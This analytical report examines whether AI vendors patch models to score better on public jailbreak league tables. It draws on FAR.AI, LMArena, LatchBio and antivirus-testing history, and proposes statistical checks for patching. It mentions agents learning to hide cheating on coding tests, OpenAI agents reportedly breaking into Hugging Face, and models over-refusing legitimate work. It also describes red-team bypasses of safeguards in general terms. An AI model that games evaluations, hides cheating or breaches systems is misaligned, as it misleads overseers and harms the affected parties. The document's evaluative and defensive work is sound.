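Moonshot made the change after the government finding but did not present it as a response. It said it did not want to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". China had proposed export controls on some AI hacking technology the week before the announcement, though Moonshot had probably prepared most of the training data by then. The government test could have influenced the decision, but so could general concern about AI-assisted hacking.

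### Fixes after a private warning

The clearest examples of vendors acting on outside tests come from private disclosure. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, FAR.AI tested the model's safeguards against misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The safeguards were stronger than those of earlier OpenAI models, but the testers bypassed all the ones that operated in real time. OpenAI mitigated the weakness before release, according to *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*. The test very likely led to the fix, since the weakness was specific and OpenAI mitigated it after the test. However, the test involved no ranking, and OpenAI was cooperating with the testers.

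Another case in the same newsletter is harder to interpret. FAR.AI measured how often models agreed, without any jailbreak, to try to persuade simulated users on harmful topics such as radicalisation. It disclosed the results to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Later versions of all three companies' models agreed far less often, with drops of more than 50 percentage points in some cases.

FAR.AI credits its disclosure for fixes at Google and OpenAI. That may be right, but GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were new releases, and vendors often train new releases to be safer in many ways at once. FAR.AI also warned all three vendors, so there was no unwarned vendor to compare them with. The newsletter asks for donations, which gives FAR.AI a reason to emphasise its own influence.

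xAI's Grok shows how easily a reader could give a table credit for a change that it did not cause. With an expert's guidance, Timm and colleagues found ten universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5. If FAR.AI had published its leaderboard between those releases, the improvement would have looked like a response to it. In fact, FAR.AI tested both models before it launched the leaderboard. Grok 4.5 also had as many universal jailbreaks as its predecessor, or more, in each of the other four areas.

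The top-ranked vendors had also worked on their safeguards before the table existed. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks in Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, the predecessors of the models that led the July ranking. Anthropic and OpenAI must have had other reasons to invest in safeguards, perhaps including their own safety policies and the prospect of regulation.

The commercial cost of refusing legitimate requests may help explain why Grok and Gemini resisted jailbreaks in biology but not in other areas. The notes from Cognitive Revolution suggest that these refusals cost vendors most in the areas that earn them the most revenue. Wrongly refusing a coding customer every day does more commercial harm than refusing an occasional student with a question about viruses. A place in a single overall ranking would have to be very valuable to outweigh that cost in cybersecurity.

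### Disputing the result and shaping the test

A vendor with a bad result can also question the test, which takes far less effort than a broad improvement or a narrow fix. After FAR.AI published its leaderboard, Rohin Shah, director of AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, replied that the results should not be taken as a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety and security.

Shah's objection was fair, since FAR.AI tested only static attacks, but it doesn't undermine the narrower finding that many of those attacks worked on Gemini. The reply shows that Google thought the ranking worth answering, which is some evidence that V is above zero for Google. V need not be large, though, because a public comment takes so little effort.

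Vendors are also helping to decide how others should measure their models. In May 2026, OpenAI published advice on designing valid outside evaluations, hoping to inform new standards. *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (OpenAI, 2026) notes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots that simply answer questions.

In November, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading AI vendors, proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026), the scale grades each jailbreak by how much capability it gives an attacker, how widely it works and how easy it is to use. It is modeled on CVSS, which security teams use to rate software flaws. The scale rates individual jailbreaks and does not rank vendors. It could help a vendor decide which problem to fix first.

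Some model developers have helped shape a league table. Artificial Analysis launched its Safety Index alongside a list of AI risks that it developed with NVIDIA and Microsoft, with support from more than twenty other organisations. The first version of the index concentrates on the harms that industry partners said concerned them most.

This involvement can be explained innocently, since companies that build AI products know which failures worry their customers. But it also gives companies with their own models some influence over what a safety ranking measures. The companies evidently thought the project was worth their time.

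The testing rules affect which fixes can improve a vendor's ranking. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their vendors' own services but runs open models locally without safety classifiers. A closed vendor could therefore raise its score by adding a filter to its service. An open vendor would have to change the model, because the same filter on its hosted service would not affect its score, even if it worked equally well for customers there.

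### Where vendors quote outside tests

Vendors might also reveal how much they value a rank by advertising it. Gray Swan makes this easy by offering a press kit for each model report in its Frontier Hazard Tracker, with charts, data, a citation line and logo files. But the tracker is too new for anyone to know whether vendors will advertise good results or change their models after bad ones.

Early coverage suggests that a small improvement may bring a vendor little favourable press. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) leads with the finding that open models fared worst as a group. An open model that overtook one or two similar models would still belong to that group.

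Vendors can choose which evidence to present in their own safety documents. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* complains that they usually compare a new model with its predecessor, which shows whether it has improved but not how it compares with competitors. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims still depend entirely on tests that companies run themselves or commission from evaluators they select. Both organisations advocate more independent testing, so they are not neutral, but their accounts suggest that vendors rely little on public rankings when making the case for their own models.

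Anthropic and OpenAI are nevertheless expanding their work with outside evaluators, according to *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026), which also reports doubts about the evaluators' independence and the state of the science. A vendor that invites outside testing can learn about weaknesses before release, as OpenAI did with GPT-5. A league table helps the vendor less in this respect, because customers may see a bad result at the same time as the vendor.

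### Buyers and governments

If buyers used the tables to choose models, vendors would have a direct financial reason to care about them. Ubicloud and Fireworks AI both published comparisons for prospective users, but Ubicloud rewarded models for refusing harmful requests, while Fireworks counted it as an advantage when a model did not refuse security tasks. Neither comparison shows that a customer switched models because of a jailbreak score.

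Procurement rules could create a stronger incentive. With the invented figures above, the $1.5 million improvement loses money in a fifty-request test because the gain from overtaking a rival is too small. Suppose a government offered a contract worth $20 million in profit, open only to models that met a minimum standard. The improvement would then pay for itself even if it raised the vendor's chance of winning by only ten percentage points.

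FAR.AI has suggested that governments use its Minimal Standard in this way, and also to decide which models to test first when budgets are limited. This remains a proposal. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes many other plans for independent assessment in the United States, including state and federal legislation, executive actions and industry schemes. A government could require independent assessment without comparing vendors, in a league table or otherwise.

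Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, doesn't expect public comparison to be enough. He has said the leaderboard's findings show the need for external standards and regulation, and has dismissed the idea that AI companies will regulate themselves.

The case of Claude Fable 5 suggests that government action can make a vendor respond quickly. The US government suspended access to the model within days of its launch, reportedly because of its cyber capabilities. Anthropic then set up a programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5. AI Frontiers links the programme to the company's need to show the government a credible process. Anyone can submit a report without signing a confidentiality agreement, and researchers can publish their findings once they agree on timing with Anthropic.

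The link to the suspension is inferred from timing and motive, but it is plausible because the programme addresses the problem that reportedly led the government to act. The programme also covers only that problem. AI Frontiers notes that it excludes jailbreaks for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and that most other AI companies exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes altogether.

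## Patching to the test and narrow fixes

A vendor that acts on a bad result can block the exact prompts that jailbroke its model, train the model to resist the technique behind them, or build a filter that catches dangerous answers however the attacker obtained them. Any of these can raise the score. Critics of fragile tables fear that vendors will stop at blocking the prompts, but that fear combines two problems that need separate names.

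Patching to the test means making a change that raises a model's score on the test items without a matching gain elsewhere. A narrow fix is a defence that stops some attacks but not the wider class they belong to, leaving close variants or other subject areas open.

Both come down to how far an improvement carries over. Suppose a change lowers the attack success rate on a table's own prompts from 40% to 10%, but only from 40% to 37% on fresh attacks of similar difficulty. The share that carries over is

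gain outside the test ÷ gain on the test = 3 ÷ 30 = 0.1

A result near 1 means the score improved because the model became harder to jailbreak, while a result near 0 means the vendor patched to the test. To measure how narrow a fix is, a tester would take the gain on close variants of the attacks the vendor set out to stop, or on attacks in other subject areas, and divide it by the gain on the targeted attacks themselves. The targeted attacks don't have to appear in any league table.

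Patching to the test and narrow fixes can each occur without the other. A vendor that blocks a prompt from social media has made a narrow fix, but its score won't change if no table uses that prompt. A vendor that responds to a bad result by building a defence against the whole family of attacks is not patching to the test. A vendor can also raise its score with no new defence, for instance by giving the tester a different model from the one it sells.

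### Sorting the hard cases

| What the vendor does | Patching to the test? | Narrow fix? | Honest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks a published jailbreak prompt | Yes, if the table uses that prompt | Yes | Yes |
| Trains on a public set of harmful requests | To the extent that the gain doesn't carry over | Depends on what the model learns | Yes, if the vendor discloses it when quoting a score on that set |
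| Adds a filter for one subject area | Only if the table tests little else | Yes, by subject | Yes |
| Submits a specially configured model | Yes | No, customers get no fix | Only if readers can tell |
| Tests many private versions and publishes the best | Partly | No, it is a way of choosing a model | Depends on disclosure |

Blocking a published prompt is ordinary security work. Many attackers can only copy existing prompts, so blocking a widely shared one stops them even if a skilled attacker could rewrite it. In Cognitive Revolution, FAR.AI's Adam Gleave cites research from Cambridge University, which found that the terrorist group Boko Haram was training its members to jailbreak models. Davies, of the UK AI Security Institute, says his team broke one model in about 10 minutes because a public attack the team already knew still worked.

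Vendors of open models should fix known vulnerabilities before release because, as Pelrine points out, a shared attack keeps working indefinitely on copies people have already downloaded. If a patch also inflates the vendor's score, the tester can write new prompts. The vendor has no good reason to leave customers exposed just to keep league table scores comparable.

Training on a public request set is also legitimate, and the JailbreakBench team suggested it. But a trained model's score on that set is weak evidence of how it handles other requests. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, warn that vendors can train against open prompts and optimise against open judges, which inflates scores without improving resistance. A vendor that trained on the set and advertised its score as proof of general security would be misleading its customers.

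The best-documented case of a specially configured model comes from a ranking of general quality, not safeguards. On Chatbot Arena, a site run by LMArena, visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. In spring 2025, Meta entered an "experimental" version of its new model, Llama 4 Maverick. The Decoder (2025) reported that this version gave longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons, which suggests that Meta had tuned it to please voters. The downloadable version ranked 32nd after LMArena added it, according to a post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

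According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, the arena did not specifically forbid customised versions, and Meta had labelled its entry correctly. The entry was still misleading, because readers were not told that the result did not apply to the freely available model. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made the customisation clearer. Testers had earlier caught the antivirus vendor Qihoo 360 doing something similar. The jailbreak equivalent would be applying stricter filters to a tester's account than to a customer's.

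### Testing many versions and publishing the best

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes a subtler practice on the same site, where a vendor could test several versions of a model in private and publish only the one with the best score. Between January and March 2025, the researchers counted 27 private versions from Meta, ahead of the Llama 4 release, and ten from Google. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes with these vendors and submits its own models to the arena.

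Even when all the versions are equally good, the best score will tend to be too high, because every score contains some luck. If the scores have a standard error of s, the best one exceeds the true score by an average of about

s × c

where c is 0.56 for two versions, 1.54 for ten, 2.0 for 27 and 2.25 for fifty.

Singh and colleagues tested this by submitting two identical copies of one Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. LMArena objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error overlap. It is right that the gap could easily be chance, since two identical models with margins that wide would differ by at least 17 points about 27% of the time. But a vendor that picks the best score benefits from such chance differences. With a standard error of about 11 points, as in the Cohere experiment, the best of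 27 identical versions would on average gain about 22 points by chance.

LMArena estimates a much smaller gain, about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes. That figure implies a standard error of about 5 points, so much of the disagreement is about how many votes each version gets. LMArena also says the advantage fades as new visitors vote. The simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion* doesn't resolve the disagreement, because one passage reports a gain of about 100 points from ten versions and another reports about 50 points from 20. LMArena adds that the simulated gain depends on a variance the researchers chose arbitrarily.

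In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena distinguishes choosing a version that is truly better from choosing one that scored higher by luck, and argues that helping vendors find their best model is part of a benchmark's purpose. The distinction is sound. Singh and colleagues also submitted two different versions of a larger Cohere model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, and this 38-point gap is harder to attribute to chance (p is about 0.03). But choosing a version that is truly better on the arena is still patching to the test if it is better only because it suits the arena's voters, as was probably the case with Meta's experimental Maverick.

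LMArena also stressed that it publishes a score only for the model a vendor releases. Willison replied that this misses the central complaint, since the vendor can still test dozens of versions and release the top scorer. LMArena has promised that if a vendor tested more than ten versions in parallel, it will mark the score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes arrive.

A jailbreak table usually has no steady supply of new votes to average out luck. Suppose a vendor tests ten equally resistant versions of a model, each with a true attack success rate of 30%, on separate random samples of fifty requests. The lowest of the ten scores will average about 20%, or about 27% if each sample has 500 requests. If all ten versions face the same fifty requests, luck will separate them less, but the vendor will tend to choose the version that happens to do well on those requests. When the requests are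 public, the vendor can do all of this without the tester's help.

Singh and colleagues also measured what a vendor gains by training on the arena's data. When they raised the share of that data in a model's final training from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 items with an AI judge and doesn't represent the live arena. That fairly limits what the experiment shows about the arena, but the ArenaHard score still more than doubled while other tasks improved little. The equivalent experiment for safeguards would be to train a model on one jailbreak table's attacks and test it on another's.

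### Signs of patching

Outsiders can rarely see what a vendor changed, but they can check whether the score behaves as it should if the model has really become more resistant to jailbreaks.

A large gap between public and held-out items, which the tester keeps from vendors, is one reason for suspicion. The held-out items may simply be harder, so the tester should compare the gap with the gap for other models:

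excess gap = (held-out rate − public rate) for this model − average (held-out rate − public rate) for the others

Suppose attacks succeed on one vendor's model 5% of the time with public items and 20% with held-out items, while the averages for other models are 12% and 16%. The vendor's gap is 15 points and the average gap is 4, so the excess is 11 points. With 100 items of each kind, the margin of error is about 9 points, so the excess probably isn't due to chance. With 50 of each, the margin is about 13 points, so the same excess could be due to chance. Small tables are easier to game, and their small samples also make gaming harder to detect.

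*Fixed or just hidden?* (2026), a theoretical study of AI agents, applies a similar check to coding tasks by comparing how often agents pass the visible tests with how often they pass all of them. In its model, training an agent not to cheat can teach it to hide the cheating instead, but the training runs it examines do not show this. Large gaps between visible and full results were less common where the penalty for cheating was higher.

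Rewording a successful attack is a more direct check. If a vendor has blocked only a string of text, the attack will work again when a tester keeps the same request and trick but changes the names, the language or the invented setting. FAR.AI is well placed to run this check. According to Timm and colleagues, it gave affected vendors the full transcripts of successful jailbreaks and shared an unredacted report with the leading companies before publication, so the companies could have blocked the exact attacks.

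Grok 4.5 had 63 universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations of attack techniques. If a later Grok resisted all 63 but a new random sample of 1,000 combinations still produced about 60, its vendor would have patched only those specific jailbreaks. If the new sample produced almost none, the fix would cover at least the 67 techniques in FAR.AI's collection. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* mentions that FAR.AI deliberately held back some attacks, and testing with those could show whether the fix extends beyond that collection.

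A sudden jump in the score just after publication is weaker evidence, especially if the vendor also released a new model, which brings many changes at once. A jump with no new release is more suspicious, but the vendor may have learned of a real problem from the table and installed a good filter.

A model may also refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, whatever it asks for. Maple and colleagues raise this possibility for the MLCommons benchmark, which tested eight open-weight models on 264 harmful requests, both plainly and inside eleven attacks. Its main measure is

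Resilience Gap = share of safe responses to plain requests − share of safe responses under attack

Unsafe responses rose from 11.08% for plain requests to 18.65% under attack, but three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without one. These models may be unusually robust, they may have failed to understand the disguised requests, or the judge may have made errors. The models may also have learned to reject the style of a jailbreak. A tester could check for this by putting a harmless request, such as one for a bread recipe, into the same role-play and seeing whether the model refuses.

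### What the evidence shows for jailbreak tables

None of these studies proves that a vendor has patched a model to do better in a jailbreak league table. Several results are consistent with this, but each has a plausible innocent explanation.

F5, which sells AI security products, describes a study of guardrail models, the filters that screen prompts for other models. One of the strongest, Qwen3Guard-8B, detected about 91% of attacks on public benchmarks but only 33.8% of unseen attacks. Most of the others also did much worse on unseen prompts, so those prompts may have been harder for all the models. The accuracy of IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell only modestly, but it was just 56% on the public benchmarks. The result is good evidence that some filters are narrow, but it doesn't show that their makers were aiming at a ranking.

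Grok 4.6 is an example of a jump. The biology company LatchBio tests whether models refuse dangerous tasks disguised as ordinary research while completing routine ones. It found that the version of Grok 4.6 then in service did significantly better than the versions it had tested earlier. xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026) advertised the model's first place in LatchBio's ranking on 1 September 2026, the same day LatchBio published its analysis. This suggests that at least one vendor thinks a good place in an outside safety ranking is worth announcing.

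The details of Grok's improvement suggest a real gain, although patching to the test could also improve a single model's results during its lifetime. LatchBio found that nearly all the refusals came from the model's own reasoning, not from filters. Grok detected when files contradicted a cover story, identified viral sequences that the testers had split into fragments, and refused a task that used a deliberately mislabelled virus. Blocking known wording would not produce that range of behaviour, though training on very similar tasks might. Testing Grok with disguises that xAI has never seen would settle whether the gain is real.

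The test is also small, with 46 dangerous tasks, of which Grok refused 59.2% on average. If each task counts as one independent item, the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 45% to 72%. That range extends below 50%, so xAI's claim that Grok was the only model above 50% on both measures is less certain than it sounds.

There is some evidence against quick patching as well. DeepSeek left V4-Pro open to a prompt that someone had already shared as an attack on its predecessor. Part of 0DIN's test is public, yet OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had 492 failures in both July and September 2026. 0DIN may not have rerun every probe, so the unchanged count doesn't prove that OpenAI did nothing. If vendors were routinely patching whatever appeared in the tables, they should have closed holes like these first.

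### Grok's improvement in biology

Evidence of narrow fixes is much stronger, particularly for fixes that cover only one subject. Timm and colleagues expected vendors to have patched widely shared prompts. They also argue that holes found by a cheap automated search are easy to patch, since the same search can generate thousands of examples for training a defence. This is plausible, but patching holes one at a time is of limited use when the techniques allow more than 100 million combinations. Timm and colleagues recommend turning each discovered jailbreak into a reusable template and testing against that.

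In their tests, Grok improved unevenly between versions 4.3 and 4.5. The number of universal jailbreaks they found with expert guidance fell from ten to none in biology but did not fall in any other area. If both versions faced the same 500 expert combinations, the drop in biology is unlikely to be luck (p is about 0.002 if the ten jailbreaks are independent).

The ten universal combinations may not be independent, however. The expert built about 22 combinations around each of 23 core techniques, so all ten could have relied on one technique, and a single patch could have stopped them. The count also depends on a threshold, so a combination that fell from 76% to 74% would no longer count as universal, although it would be almost as useful to an attacker.

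FAR.AI's judge adds to the doubt, because it missed about a third of successful biology jailbreaks, more than in any other area. At that rate, an attack that worked on every biology request would score only about 67%, below the 75% needed. The judge presumably misses fewer successes when an attack is very strong, since FAR.AI still found ten attacks that reached the threshold for Grok 4.3. But it could still have missed some effective attacks on Grok 4.5, where FAR.AI found none. Since the same judge scored both versions, the evidence that the number of effective attacks fell is stronger than the evidence that it fell to zero.

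The leaderboard itself can't have caused the change, because FAR.AI launched it three weeks after Grok 4.5 came out, which was on 8 July 2026 according to the blog of Penligent, a security company.

xAI's next move doesn't look like an attempt to climb that table either. Its September announcement was about biology, the one area where FAR.AI had found no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5. A vendor trying to improve its place would have worked on cyber or chemistry, and publicised the result. xAI may have strengthened those areas too without saying so.

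### Five hours or ten minutes

Davies's team needed 5 hours to jailbreak a model for biological misuse, but only 10 minutes to get other harmful content from the same model. He attributes this thirtyfold difference to companies' dedicated work on a small set of misuse requests. That focus also explains how a company can report strong safeguards while people on social media, who are testing different requests, quickly get the same model to produce something offensive.

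Attack time rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours between two models released six months apart, which suggests a broader improvement. Blocking the public attack used in the 10-minute jailbreak would have lengthened the time somewhat, but a team with two years' experience and a stock of other methods still needed most of a working day. Davies calls attack time a rough measure, and a team with different tools could get different figures.

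A fix can also be lost in the next generation of a model. In an earlier newsletter, FAR.AI credited its warnings about harmful persuasion with prompting fixes at Google and OpenAI. Its follow-up, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, found that GPT and Claude models had improved further but Gemini 3 Pro had lost Gemini 2.5 Pro's improvement. The test measured willingness to persuade, without any jailbreak, but a vendor could likewise fail to carry a jailbreak defence from one model into the next.

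### Why vendors secured biology first

A vendor with limited staff has good reason to start where one successful jailbreak could do the most harm. Gleave told Cognitive Revolution that vendors started with biology, that many of their voluntary commitments concentrated on it, and that safeguards take about a year of work before they are ready for use. On this account, a vendor with strong biology defences and weak chemistry defences is at an early stage of a sensible plan.

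Biology may also be easier to defend. Gleave points to a scheme from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio that sorts requests into tiers. Under this scheme, growing things in a petri dish is harmless, making bacteria resistant to antibiotics is for trusted users only, and no model should explain how to turn anthrax into an aerosol. Chemistry is harder to divide up because international conventions already list the main chemical weapons, so the sensitive knowledge is mostly about manufacturing, which has many lawful uses.

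The ambiguity of chemistry can't excuse all of the failures, because half of FAR.AI's requests openly state a harmful aim. Even a combination that succeeded on all 36 technical requests in an area would have to succeed on 18 of the 36 openly harmful ones to count as universal. Gleave charitably suggests that vendors don't bother to defend against stated intent because an attacker would just rephrase the request, but he doesn't find that a good excuse. In a long project, an attacker will struggle to hide the aim, so a model that notices it would have an advantage.

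Gleave's more mundane explanation is that some companies never made the remaining areas a top priority. Priorities do differ between developers. He says that FAR.AI has reported universal jailbreaks it considered severe, and that one developer replied that they were "not on our road map", while another treated similar findings as an emergency.

Severity, ease, lost revenue and neglect could each explain strong biology defences without a league table, so the pattern alone can't show which mattered most. If vendors were chasing scores, their coverage would follow the subjects a table tests and expand when the table adds one. A tester could check for this by adding a subject area without notice, measuring every model on it at once, and measuring again after publishing the results.

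### Broader defences and their costs

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best-known attempt at a broader defence. These filters screen conversations for dangerous content and are trained from written rules about what to allow and block. Anthropic deployed them with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, according to Timm and colleagues. Davies's team found attacks on them and worked with Anthropic on fixes.

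A filter that reads the model's answer can detect instructions for making a nerve agent without detecting the role-play that produced them, so it can stop attacks that nobody has listed. It may still be limited to certain subjects, since a filter trained on biology may miss a cyberattack. An attacker can also try to disguise the answer, for example by asking for it in code. Monitoring the model's reasoning helps catch disguised answers. Gleave finds that even a jailbroken model usually writes out its harmful plan in plain language before it answers.

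FAR.AI's results offer indirect evidence that this approach works, since none of its 1,500 combinations was a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5. But that model also has refusal training and other protections, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the classifiers. FAR.AI also used only static attacks, and researchers have used adaptive attacks to defeat defences that scored well on static tests.

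Screening every conversation with a second large model would be expensive. Gleave describes Anthropic's newer classifiers as working in stages. A probe, a very small model that reads the main model's internal activity, checks every conversation at little extra cost. Anthropic sets the probe's threshold low, so it misses very few harmful requests but wrongly flags many harmless ones. A more careful check can then follow.

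An example with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose a service receives a million harmless requests and 1,000 harmful ones:

| Stage | Harmless requests | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Received | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Flagged by the probe | 100,000 (10%) | 990 (99%) |
| Blocked after the second check | 1,000 (1% of those flagged) | About 940 (95% of those flagged) |

If the second check costs half as much as running the main model, applying it to every request would add 50% to the computing bill, while applying it only to flagged requests would add about 5%. The service wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless requests, but harmful requests are so rare that more than half of the requests it blocks are harmless. A vendor that made the second check stricter to catch the 50 or so harmful requests that still get past it could easily block thousands more harmless ones.

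Adding layers helps less than multiplying their failure rates suggests, because layers can fail on the same attacks. Gleave estimates that a good layer might catch 80% of attacks or more. At 80%, two layers that failed independently would let through 4% of attacks, while two that always failed on the same attacks would let through 20%. Probes make shared failures more likely because they depend on the same internal activity as the model they protect, so an attack that misleads the model may also mislead the probe.

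Filters also make quick fixes easier. According to Gleave, retraining the main model after someone finds a jailbreak is slow and expensive, but retraining an outer filter is not. Quick retraining shortens the time a new jailbreak stays useful, much as a software patch does. It also supports the premise that a vendor can raise its score more easily than its resistance to jailbreaks, because a few examples of a table's attacks may be enough to retrain the filter against them.

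Over-refusal is the drawback that customers notice. A vendor can make a filter more robust by blocking a wide range of requests related to dangerous subjects, but this also blocks legitimate work. LatchBio reports that models with stricter refusals often decline harmless tasks, including designing cancer vaccines and reasoning about how drugs act in the body. In cybersecurity, over-refusal can hinder defence. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Gleave says, investigators had to analyse the attack with an open-weight model because the closed models refused to help.

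xAI calls the danger of over-refusal as serious as that of aiding misuse. Its own result suggests that vendors can reduce the conflict by improving the model's judgement instead of widening its filters. LatchBio found that Grok 4.6 was better than the other models at refusing disguised dangers without giving up routine work, and saw no mistaken refusals on its other biology tests. Even so, Grok completed only 64.8% of the routine tasks in the refusal test and went along with about two in five of the dangerous ones.

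## How antivirus vendors gamed comparative tests

Antivirus labs have caught vendors tuning products to their tests, but nobody has shown that an AI vendor patched a model to score better on a jailbreak league table. Labs and magazines have published antivirus test results since the 1990s, so there is a record of what vendors did to raise their scores and how their customers fared.

In a typical test, a lab installs each product on the same kind of computer, runs it against a collection of malicious files and counts how many it detects. The lab also scans clean files, because otherwise a product could get a perfect score by flagging everything. It then ranks the products or certifies those that meet a fixed standard, and vendors advertise the results.

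Antivirus test collections can be very large. AV-Comparatives' *File Detection Test March 2015* (2015), from an Austrian lab, covered 21 products and 131,189 malicious files. If the files were independent, a product that detected 99% of them would have a margin of error of about 0.05 percentage points, whereas the margin in a fifty-request jailbreak test can be 14 points. Many malicious files are variants of the same program, so the true antivirus margin is wider, but sampling error was rarely the main problem with these tests.

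### The WildList and the VB100 award

For years, the best-known antivirus certificate relied on a test set that vendors could look up in advance. The set came from the WildList, a record of viruses that were infecting real computers, which excluded the thousands that existed only in researchers' collections. Landesman (2007), in *The wild WildList*, dates the list to 1993. According to Bontchev (1999), in *The WildList*, volunteers around the world sent in samples, and a virus entered the main part of the list once two of them had reported it.

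In January 1998, the British magazine Virus Bulletin introduced the VB 100% award, later called the VB100, for products that detected every virus on a public list. Virus Bulletin (1998) said that vendors would usually have at least two weeks after a list update to submit a product. In its view, a product that still missed a listed virus showed that its vendor's research was lagging. The award was free, and vendors couldn't ask for a retest. By 2008, a product also had to avoid flagging clean files as malicious.

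Vendors valued the award. Bitdefender (2007) announced a pass as proof that its product was among the most secure available. In *The Anti-Malware Certification Problem*, Seltzer (2008) wrote that missing a single listed virus probably excluded a product from some contracts. No one has yet produced evidence this strong that vendors gain from doing well in public jailbreak tables.

Bontchev complained that the list was too easy a target. It held two or three hundred viruses, when researchers knew of more than 43,000. One major vendor had publicly said that it would concentrate on the listed viruses and treat the rest as secondary. Most products scored close to 100%, so the award could not distinguish a good product from a mediocre one. Bontchev wanted buyers to conclude that a product was bad if it failed, but only worth considering if it passed.

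Concentrating on the WildList was reasonable while it matched what was infecting people, but by 2007 it no longer did. In *The WildList is dead, long live the WildList!*, Marx and Dessmann (2007) reported that their German lab, AV-TEST, was receiving around 225,000 new malicious files a month, while the WildList was adding about 20 entries. These figures aren't directly comparable, because one family of malware can include thousands of files. But the list included only programs that copy themselves, and by one vendor's count, 83% of new malware in early 2007 was Trojan horses, which don't copy themselves. The list also came out about 40 days after the month it described, and some testers used editions that were three months old.

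By then, vendors were doing some work that had little value outside the test. In The Register's *Trend withdraws from 'irrelevant' VB100 anti-virus test* (2008), Raimund Genes of the vendor Trend Micro complained that companies had to keep old signatures, the patterns that identify known viruses, just to do well in the VB100. The extra signatures slowed their products. Seltzer found two Windows 95 viruses on the April 2008 list, although hardly any major vendor was still seeking certification for Windows 95.

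Genes had a motive to attack the test. According to SC Magazine's *Trend Micro to boycott security tests*, Trend had entered two of the last five rounds and failed both, and Genes conceded that cynics who suspected sour grapes were "slightly right". But others in the industry said similar things. AV-Comparatives' *The “undead” WildList* recalls a 2007 workshop where most of the vendors' technical staff admitted they liked the list because tests based on it were easy to pass and good for marketing. In iTnews' *Symantec pledges support to VB100 tests*, a Symantec spokesman disagreed with Trend, saying the list was still valid and customers needed a third-party test.

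Whether or not the VB100 was easy, well-known products kept failing it. eWeek listed BitDefender Antivirus 2008, the product in the 2007 announcement, among those that failed another round. iTnews' *Trend Micro fails anti-malware test* describes a round in which six of 20 products failed because of false alarms. They included all three from Trend Micro, which had mistaken a Microsoft development tool for spyware. These failures support John Hawes's defence of the test in *A commitment to quality and reliability* (2008). Hawes, who worked for Virus Bulletin, wrote that the VB100 had never ranked products by how many viruses they detected. He said it checked that a vendor was competent, and that one pass or failure meant little without a steady record.

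### Who decided what was on the list

Vendors saw the test set in advance and also had some influence over it, because many of the volunteers who reported viruses worked for antivirus companies. Bontchev gives the example of ColdApe, a virus that sent a taunting email from infected computers to the editor of Virus Bulletin, who therefore knew of hundreds of infected sites. After about 15 weeks, none of the list's other reporters had submitted the virus, even though many victims were customers of large vendors that had reporters. Bontchev suspected that some vendors avoided reporting viruses that their current products missed.

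Bontchev's own data support a more innocent explanation, that so few victims submitted samples that a virus could easily stay off the list without anyone suppressing it. Another virus uploaded a file to his employer's server whenever it spread, and he estimated that it had infected tens of thousands of computers, but only two victims sent in a sample. Eight years later, Marx and Dessmann also raised the suspicion that vendors were keeping viruses off the list, but labelled it pure speculation.

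### Tests that vendors could not prepare for

Marx and Dessmann proposed testing old versions of products against newer malware. For the May 2007 list, a tester would use each product as it stood at the start of June, more than a month before the list came out. Vendors could not yet have copied the list, so their products would have to detect the listed viruses through the vendors' own research or more general methods. Marx and Dessmann warned that the results could mislead until the list improved.

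Virus Bulletin also moved to fresher files. Its *VB100 comparative review on Windows 7 Pro 64-bit* (2015) still used a WildList released a week before the deadline, but it also tested products against samples that Virus Bulletin's labs had first seen no more than two weeks before each part of the test. According to the security company Cyren, an extended version of the WildList without the rule about self-copying had become available to testers in August 2011.

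Another weakness was that labs often only scanned stored files. Products had begun to watch how programs behave and to block dangerous websites, and these scans did not test either feature. In a dynamic test, the lab runs the attack on a live computer and checks whether the product stops it. Kalkuhl and Harley, of the rival vendors Kaspersky and ESET, argued that dynamic tests with small, carefully checked samples are more realistic and less prone to bias.

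Live testing makes scores less precise. If a lab runs 500 live attacks and a product stops 98% of them, its score has a margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points. That is too wide to separate it reliably from a rival that stops 99%, even when both products face the same attacks.

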